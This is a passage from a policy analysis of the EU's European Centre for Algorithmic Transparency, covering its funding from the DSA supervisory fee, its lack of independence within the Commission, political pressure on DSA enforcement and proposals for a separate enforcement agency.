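The Commission's operational and administrative costs for 2025 were EUR 7.592 million below its estimate. If the estimate had included another EUR 7 million for ECAT, the lower payment would account for most of that gap. But the Commission attributed the gap in particular to IT, travel and Board meetings, and did not mention ECAT. This is weak evidence that it never planned a second payment of that size, which would again fit a multi-year agreement.

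### What the Commission has planned for 2026 and 2027

The estimates for both years mention ECAT only where they count the DG CNECT staff who manage work with it. The Commission gives no figure for the centre's funding and, unlike in 2023, does not state that another source is paying for it.

The Commission recorded ECAT's payment in 2025 under supervisory capacity-building, and the budget for that heading roughly limits what ECAT can receive from the fee. This budget is EUR 2.76 million for 2026 and EUR 5.5 million for 2027, and it must also cover training, workshops, cooperation with other public bodies and contracts to monitor compliance. If the Commission keeps to these plans and leaves ECAT under the same heading, ECAT cannot receive EUR 7 million from the fee in either year. However, the estimates again allow money to move between operational categories, and the 2024 accounts show how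 far actual spending can differ from the plan. The Commission should publish the figure for 2026 by the end of March 2027.

### The JRC's own budget

The JRC gets most of its money from the EU's research programmes, Horizon Europe for general research and Euratom for nuclear research. This core funding pays for staff, sites and scientific work. The JRC also earns income from additional work for other Commission departments, including DG CNECT. A single unit can draw on both sources, so a payment from DG CNECT may not cover the full cost of the scientists who do the work.

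ECAT must have income besides the fee, if only because its unit's research for EU policy on AI falls outside the fee-funded tasks.

The figures for 2025 support the same conclusion. In that year's cost report, the Commission put the average yearly cost of an official at EUR 237,657 and of a contract agent at EUR 126,839. At those rates, EUR 1 million would have paid for about four officials or eight contract agents. The planned team of 30 would have cost EUR 3.8 million even if all of them were contract agents.

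The fee's separate staff costs probably don't include ECAT's salaries either, because the recruits the Commission lists for 2024 and 2025 joined DG CNECT, the Legal Service and the Commission's offices in member states, not the JRC. Unless ECAT is far smaller than planned, most of its 2025 payroll therefore came from somewhere else, such as Digital Europe, the JRC's core funding or an earlier payment from DG CNECT.

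The cost reports do not show how much core funding the JRC gives ECAT, so nobody outside the Commission can work out the centre's full budget. The three published amounts add up to EUR 23.03 million for a little over three years. The true total could be lower, because some of the first EUR 15.03 million may have gone to others, or higher, because the sum leaves out the JRC's own spending.

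## How independent ECAT is

ECAT has no legal independence. It is a unit of the Commission, and the Commission decides what happens to its findings. The JRC's rules on scientific integrity give some protection to the research ECAT publishes, but much less to its confidential work on DSA cases. No one is known to have suppressed or altered an ECAT finding. But the Commission is under heavy political pressure over the DSA, and ECAT has few ways to object if that pressure determines the outcome of a case.

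### Legal status

ECAT has no legal personality, so it cannot sign contracts, employ staff or go to court in its own name. It has no board, and the DSA does not mention it. Article 64 of the DSA requires the Commission to develop EU expertise in supervising platforms, but the Commission could do that without ECAT.

ECAT has no investigative powers of its own either. Its scientists can join an inspection if the Commission authorises them, but they cannot start one. When ECAT opened, the Commission announced that the centre would inspect companies' systems "whenever required by the Commission", as quoted in *European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency opens* (2023), a notice from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

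The JRC's legal basis adds little to ECAT's independence. The *Commission Decision of 10 April 1996* made the JRC an "independent Directorate-General", meaning that it has autonomy in its management and does not belong to another department. The Commission appoints the JRC's Director-General, who determines its internal organisation and could merge ECAT into another unit, or close it, without new legislation.

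He would have to ask the JRC's Board of Governors for its opinion on such matters, but the Board has no veto. If the Commission rejects the Board's opinion on a question the Commission decides, it must wait up to a month while the Board reconsiders. It can then go ahead, provided it explains its decision to the Council.

Unlike ECAT, the EU's Anti-Money Laundering Authority (AMLA) has legal personality and its own founding regulation, from 2024. Its executive board, a chair and five full-time members, can fine the financial groups AMLA supervises. According to *The case for a European Union digital enforcement authority* (2026), a policy brief from the Brussels economic think tank Bruegel, the Council can remove the chair only for serious misconduct or if she no longer meets the conditions for the post. Closing AMLA would take a new EU law. ECAT's head has no comparable protection, and the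 JRC can move him to another post.

### Who pays, and what they can influence

The 1996 decision refers to a "customer/contractor principle" in the JRC's relations with other departments. When DG CNECT pays for ECAT's help, it is the customer. It can have influence without asking for a particular answer, by not ordering a study of an awkward subject or by ordering less work the following year. The unexplained fall in ECAT's fee income in 2025 shows how little outsiders can learn about such choices.

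ECAT's other income reduces this dependence, because scientists paid from the JRC's core funding keep their jobs even if DG CNECT orders less work. DG CNECT also has a reason to want accurate findings, since the Commission may have to defend its decisions in court against a company's own engineers. That should discourage DG CNECT from pressing ECAT to exaggerate a breach, but it could still decide not to look for one.

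The companies that pay the supervisory fee have no say in ECAT's work. The fee is compulsory, and its amount does not depend on what investigators find. The companies' court cases could leave the Commission with less to spend on expertise, including ECAT's, but litigation would be a slow and very imprecise way to weaken ECAT in particular.

Because ECAT employs its own scientists, companies are also less likely to influence it through outside experts. *Closing the EU Enforcement Gap* (Zenner and Koomen, 2026) warns that regulators without technical staff depend on such experts, who may have undisclosed ties to the companies under scrutiny. ECAT's staff are subject to the EU's Staff Regulations, which forbid officials to take instructions from anyone outside their institution.

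Fees can protect a regulator from political pressure on its budget, as Bruegel points out, if the regulator collects and keeps them itself. ECAT does neither, so any protection the fee provides goes to the Commission as a whole.

### Open research and confidential casework

The Joint Research Centre (JRC) promises "independent, evidence-based knowledge" in its *JRC mission statement & work programme*. Its undated slides, *Editorial review in international organisations*, define independence more exactly as freedom from private, commercial and national interests, but do not mention the Commission's own interests. A 2024 JRC leaflet describes a work programme that supports the Commission's political priorities. Politics therefore legitimately influences which subjects the JRC studies, and its integrity rules are meant to protect how it studies them.

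Loevestam, Bremer-Hoffmann and colleagues (2025) describe these rules in an article about the JRC's framework for scientific integrity and research ethics, which includes a scientific integrity officer, a research ethics board, guidelines for responsible research and an editorial review board. The editorial review board dates from 2020 and has a full-time editor-in-chief and 18 part-time editors, according to the slides. Reviewers from across the JRC check a publication's methods, look for bias and assess whether the evidence supports the conclusions.

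These are real checks, but the researchers' own colleagues carry them out. According to the slides, discussions with other international organisations also led to the conclusion that managing reputational risk may matter more to such organisations than to universities. A reviewer concerned about reputation might hesitate to approve a sound paper that would embarrass the Commission. There is no evidence that this has happened to ECAT. Loevestam and colleagues also discuss possible gaps in the framework.

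Joint Research Centre (JRC) publications can also carry a disclaimer, like the one in *JRC Essentials*, that their contents do not necessarily reflect the Commission's position. This lets scientists publish results that the Commission has not endorsed.

The DSA's confidentiality rules apply to ECAT's casework. Article 84 forbids the Commission, its officials and its outside experts from disclosing information covered by professional secrecy. Article 79 allows the Commission to use what it learns from requests for information, interviews and inspections only for the purposes of the DSA. An ECAT scientist who sees a platform's internal ranking data during an investigation therefore cannot publish it in a journal article, but could publish a test of the same platform that used dummy accounts and no confidential information.

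There are good reasons for secrecy, since an investigation may involve trade secrets and the company may have done nothing wrong. But secrecy prevents other researchers from examining and repeating the work, which is the most important check on science. The JRC's editorial review is designed for publications, and it is unclear from public descriptions whether anyone outside ECAT reviews a confidential report before it goes to DG CNECT.

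### When the Commission sets evidence aside

The DSA allows the Commission to open proceedings but does not require it to. If ECAT's tests suggest that a video platform still recommends self-harm videos to teenagers, DG CNECT can decide not to pursue the case. ECAT's head can then object through the JRC's hierarchy, and the commissioner responsible for the JRC can raise the matter in the College. But ECAT cannot open the case itself, publish the file or ask a court to intervene.

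The Staff Regulations protect officials who report suspected illegal activity or serious misconduct, in some circumstances including reports to the Parliament or the Court of Auditors. A decision to give priority to another case is not normally illegal or serious misconduct, so the rules would not usually protect an official who reported one.

If the Commission pursues the case, the company can see the file, so its lawyers can challenge any ECAT findings that the Commission relies on. If the Commission finds a breach, it must also publish its decision, with the confidential parts removed. However, the company cannot see the Commission's internal documents, and ECAT's unused analyses may well count as internal because ECAT is part of the Commission. Outsiders are therefore much more likely to see the evidence that the Commission used than the evidence it set aside, including any that favoured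 the company.

A national Digital Services Coordinator that suspects a breach can ask the Commission to assess it, and academic researchers can run their own tests, but neither can force the Commission to impose a fine.

### Political pressure and documented interference

The DSA requires "complete independence" of the national coordinators but not of the Commission, as Harfst, Mast and Schulz point out in *Independence as a Desideratum* (2025), an article on the constitutional law site Verfassungsblog. They add that officials must bring important or politically sensitive decisions, including findings of a breach by platforms from outside the EU, to the College.

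Their main example of political overreach is a public letter from Thierry Breton, then the commissioner responsible for the DSA. He wrote to Elon Musk, the owner of X, in August 2024 to warn him about harmful content before Musk interviewed Donald Trump live on the platform. Civil society groups called on Breton to stop politicising the law.

Since Trump's return to office, the worry has mostly been that the Commission will do too little. In August 2025 Trump threatened to sanction EU officials who enforce the DSA, according to Bruegel's *It is time for an independent European Digital Authority* (2025). That December the US imposed visa restrictions on Breton, who had already left office. The Verfassungsblog article cites a press report that the Commission was weighing the risk of antagonising Trump as it considered how large a fine to give X. The Commission fined X EUR 120 million in December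 2025, but outsiders cannot tell whether the pressure affected the amount.

The most direct report of intervention in a finished case concerns competition law. Zenner and Koomen, citing the German newspaper Handelsblatt, write that in early 2026 Commission President Ursula von der Leyen personally directed the delay of a fine over Google Search that the competition department had already prepared. ECAT has no known connection with the case, but if the report is right, the Commission's leadership can stall a case after the specialists have done their work.

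Some evidence favours the Commission. In March 2026, Bruegel found "as yet no evidence" that the Commission had enforced the DSA incorrectly, but noted that wrongful inaction is very hard to prove. The Italian think tank IAI counted documents connected with the Digital Markets Act and found that the monthly rate rose by about 18% after Trump's inauguration, from 3.44 to 4.05. That count offers limited reassurance because it concerns a different law and does not measure how tough the documents are.

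### The case for a separate enforcer

Proposals for an independent platform regulator are older than the DSA. *Platform Oversight in the DSA Draft* (2021), from the German think tank SNV, argued that a dedicated agency would not be distracted by other regulatory tasks. Later arguments for independence focus on political pressure, and Bruegel makes the most developed one.

The Commission negotiates trade with the governments whose companies it supervises. It may therefore treat American platforms leniently to avoid tariffs, or punish them excessively to please European industry. Bruegel considers the risk greatest under the DSA because of the law's links to freedom of speech.

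Its brief includes a small game-theory model, which can be illustrated with invented numbers. Suppose the EU gains 2 and the US loses 1 from enforcement against an American platform, and each side loses 5 in a trade war. The EU then enforces and the US does not retaliate, because retaliation would raise its loss from 1 to 6. But if the US can convince the EU that it will retaliate regardless, the EU expects −3 from enforcing and 0 from doing nothing, so the Commission backs down. An independent agency would have no power to trade enforcement for tariff relief. The US could then only choose between losing 1 and losing 6, and would have little reason to carry out its threat.

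The model leaves out the EU's legislators, who could still weaken the DSA under the same threat. But they would have to do so by public vote, which is harder than quietly delaying a decision.

Limited evidence suggests that independence improves enforcement. Bruegel cites Koop and Hanretty's study of competition authorities in 30 OECD countries, which found that authorities with more formal independence had better reputations for the quality of their work. It also cites Ma, who found that the benefit disappears when independence exists only on paper.

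Bruegel would give the new agency the power to investigate and fine platforms, with a board like AMLA's. The Commission could still designate services and make the final decision on broad principles. The agency would start with staff from DG CNECT's DSA team and ECAT, and Bruegel estimates it would need 200 to 250 people. The Commission already plans to have 270 people on fee-funded tasks, so the case for an agency depends more on who controls the staff than on how many there are.

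In *Europe's Digital Rules Need an Independent Enforcer*, Zenner and Koomen (2026) call for a broader agency that would also enforce the Digital Markets Act and parts of the AI Act. Zenner runs the office of Axel Voss, a conservative member of the European Parliament, but wrote in a personal capacity. Zenner and Koomen would create the agency by converting the European Health and Digital Executive Agency, which manages EU funding programmes, during the 2028–2034 budget period. In their longer paper, they propose giving the new agency 450 to 500 staff and redirecting the supervisory fee to it, and they suggest ECAT as its knowledge base.

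### The case for the present design

Because ECAT is part of the Commission, its staff can examine data and algorithms that platforms must open to the Commission and that few outside scientists see. The Commission does not have to transfer this material to another body. A separate technical institute would need legal rights to the same data and its own confidentiality rules.

Speed was one of the original arguments for putting enforcement in the Commission. *Better Oversee Big Tech and Enforce Platforms Laws in the EU* (2022), a study for the Greens/EFA group in the European Parliament, accepted that the choice might be justified in the short term because creating a new institution takes time. Bruegel expects that setting up a DSA agency would now take three to four years, and the Verfassungsblog article warns that moving enforcement out of the Commission could disrupt current cases and lose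 expertise.

In 2020 the Commission proposed that national authorities take the main role in enforcement, but the member states insisted on central enforcement. One likely reason was the fear that large companies would gain too much influence over the authority in the country where they had their headquarters. An independent EU agency could also avoid this problem, but returning the power to national authorities could not.

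The main legal objection is the Meroni doctrine, named after a 1958 judgment of the Court of Justice. The court held that EU institutions (then those of the Coal and Steel Community) may delegate clearly defined executive powers to outside bodies, but not wide discretion that amounts to making policy. In 2014 it relaxed this limit when it upheld the emergency power of ESMA, the EU's securities regulator, to restrict short selling (betting that a share price will fall). ESMA could have some discretion because the law set precise conditions and the courts could review its decisions.

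Measuring how often a platform shows teenagers self-harm videos is technical work, but deciding whether the platform has done enough about it can mean weighing safety against freedom of expression, which is closer to policy. Bruegel argues that the Commission's guidelines are narrowing its discretion in such decisions, and that an agency could therefore take over most enforcement of the DSA without a change to the EU treaties. That is plausible after the 2014 judgment, but no court has ruled on such an agency.

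The doctrine is a much weaker objection to making only ECAT independent, because a body that tests systems and reports the results takes no binding decisions. In 2019 a German government commission proposed a similar agency, which would analyse digital markets but have no enforcement powers. Zenner and Koomen reject this model because they think the EU's problem is an inability to act, which more information will not solve. They are right that an independent ECAT could not make the Commission impose a fine. But if ECAT had the right to publish a non-confidential summary of its findings, the Commission would find it harder to ignore those findings without giving a reason.

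The Verfassungsblog article suggests a more modest model for the whole enforcement team, based on Eurostat, the EU's statistical office. Eurostat is part of the Commission, but EU law forbids its Director-General from taking instructions on certain statistical tasks. A similar rule could protect ECAT's methods and conclusions without affecting its access to data. The Commission would still control ECAT's budget and appointments, and ECAT would lack the support that the EU treaties give Eurostat's position.

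None of these changes is imminent. On 4 December 2026 the Commission opened a call for evidence for its evaluation of the DSA, which it aims to complete by November 2027. The Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on Digital Services Act* lists topics such as the law's scope and its complaint procedures, but not who should enforce it.

### Outside checks

The EU courts are the strongest check on ECAT evidence that leads to a penalty, because they can annul the decision or change the fine. They have much less opportunity to review inaction. The DSA lets the Commission decide whether to open proceedings, so it would be difficult to prove that the Commission had a duty to act.

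The European Parliament can put written questions to the Commission, summon commissioners to hearings and refuse to approve the Commission's accounts. It can also dismiss the entire Commission, but that is too drastic for a dispute about one platform. In November 2025, according to press reports cited by Bruegel, the Socialists and Democrats group asked for a formal inquiry into whether the Commission had failed to enforce the DSA.

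The Parliament has less control over the supervisory fee than over most spending, because the fee is assigned revenue, which comes on top of the sums the Parliament votes each year. The European Court of Auditors can examine how the Commission spends the fee and whether it gets value for money, but the Court has no mandate to decide whether a platform broke the DSA.

The yearly cost report is important because the DSA requires the Commission to send it to the Parliament and the Council for the sake of accountability. The first report was due by 31 March 2024, but the Commission adopted it only on 6 November, more than seven months late. The Commission blamed the delay on setting up new budget processes and internal decision-making procedures. The delay was the subject of written question E-002017/2024 in the Parliament.

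The Commission published the next two reports on time. They do not list the work DG CNECT ordered from ECAT, so members would have to ask about it.
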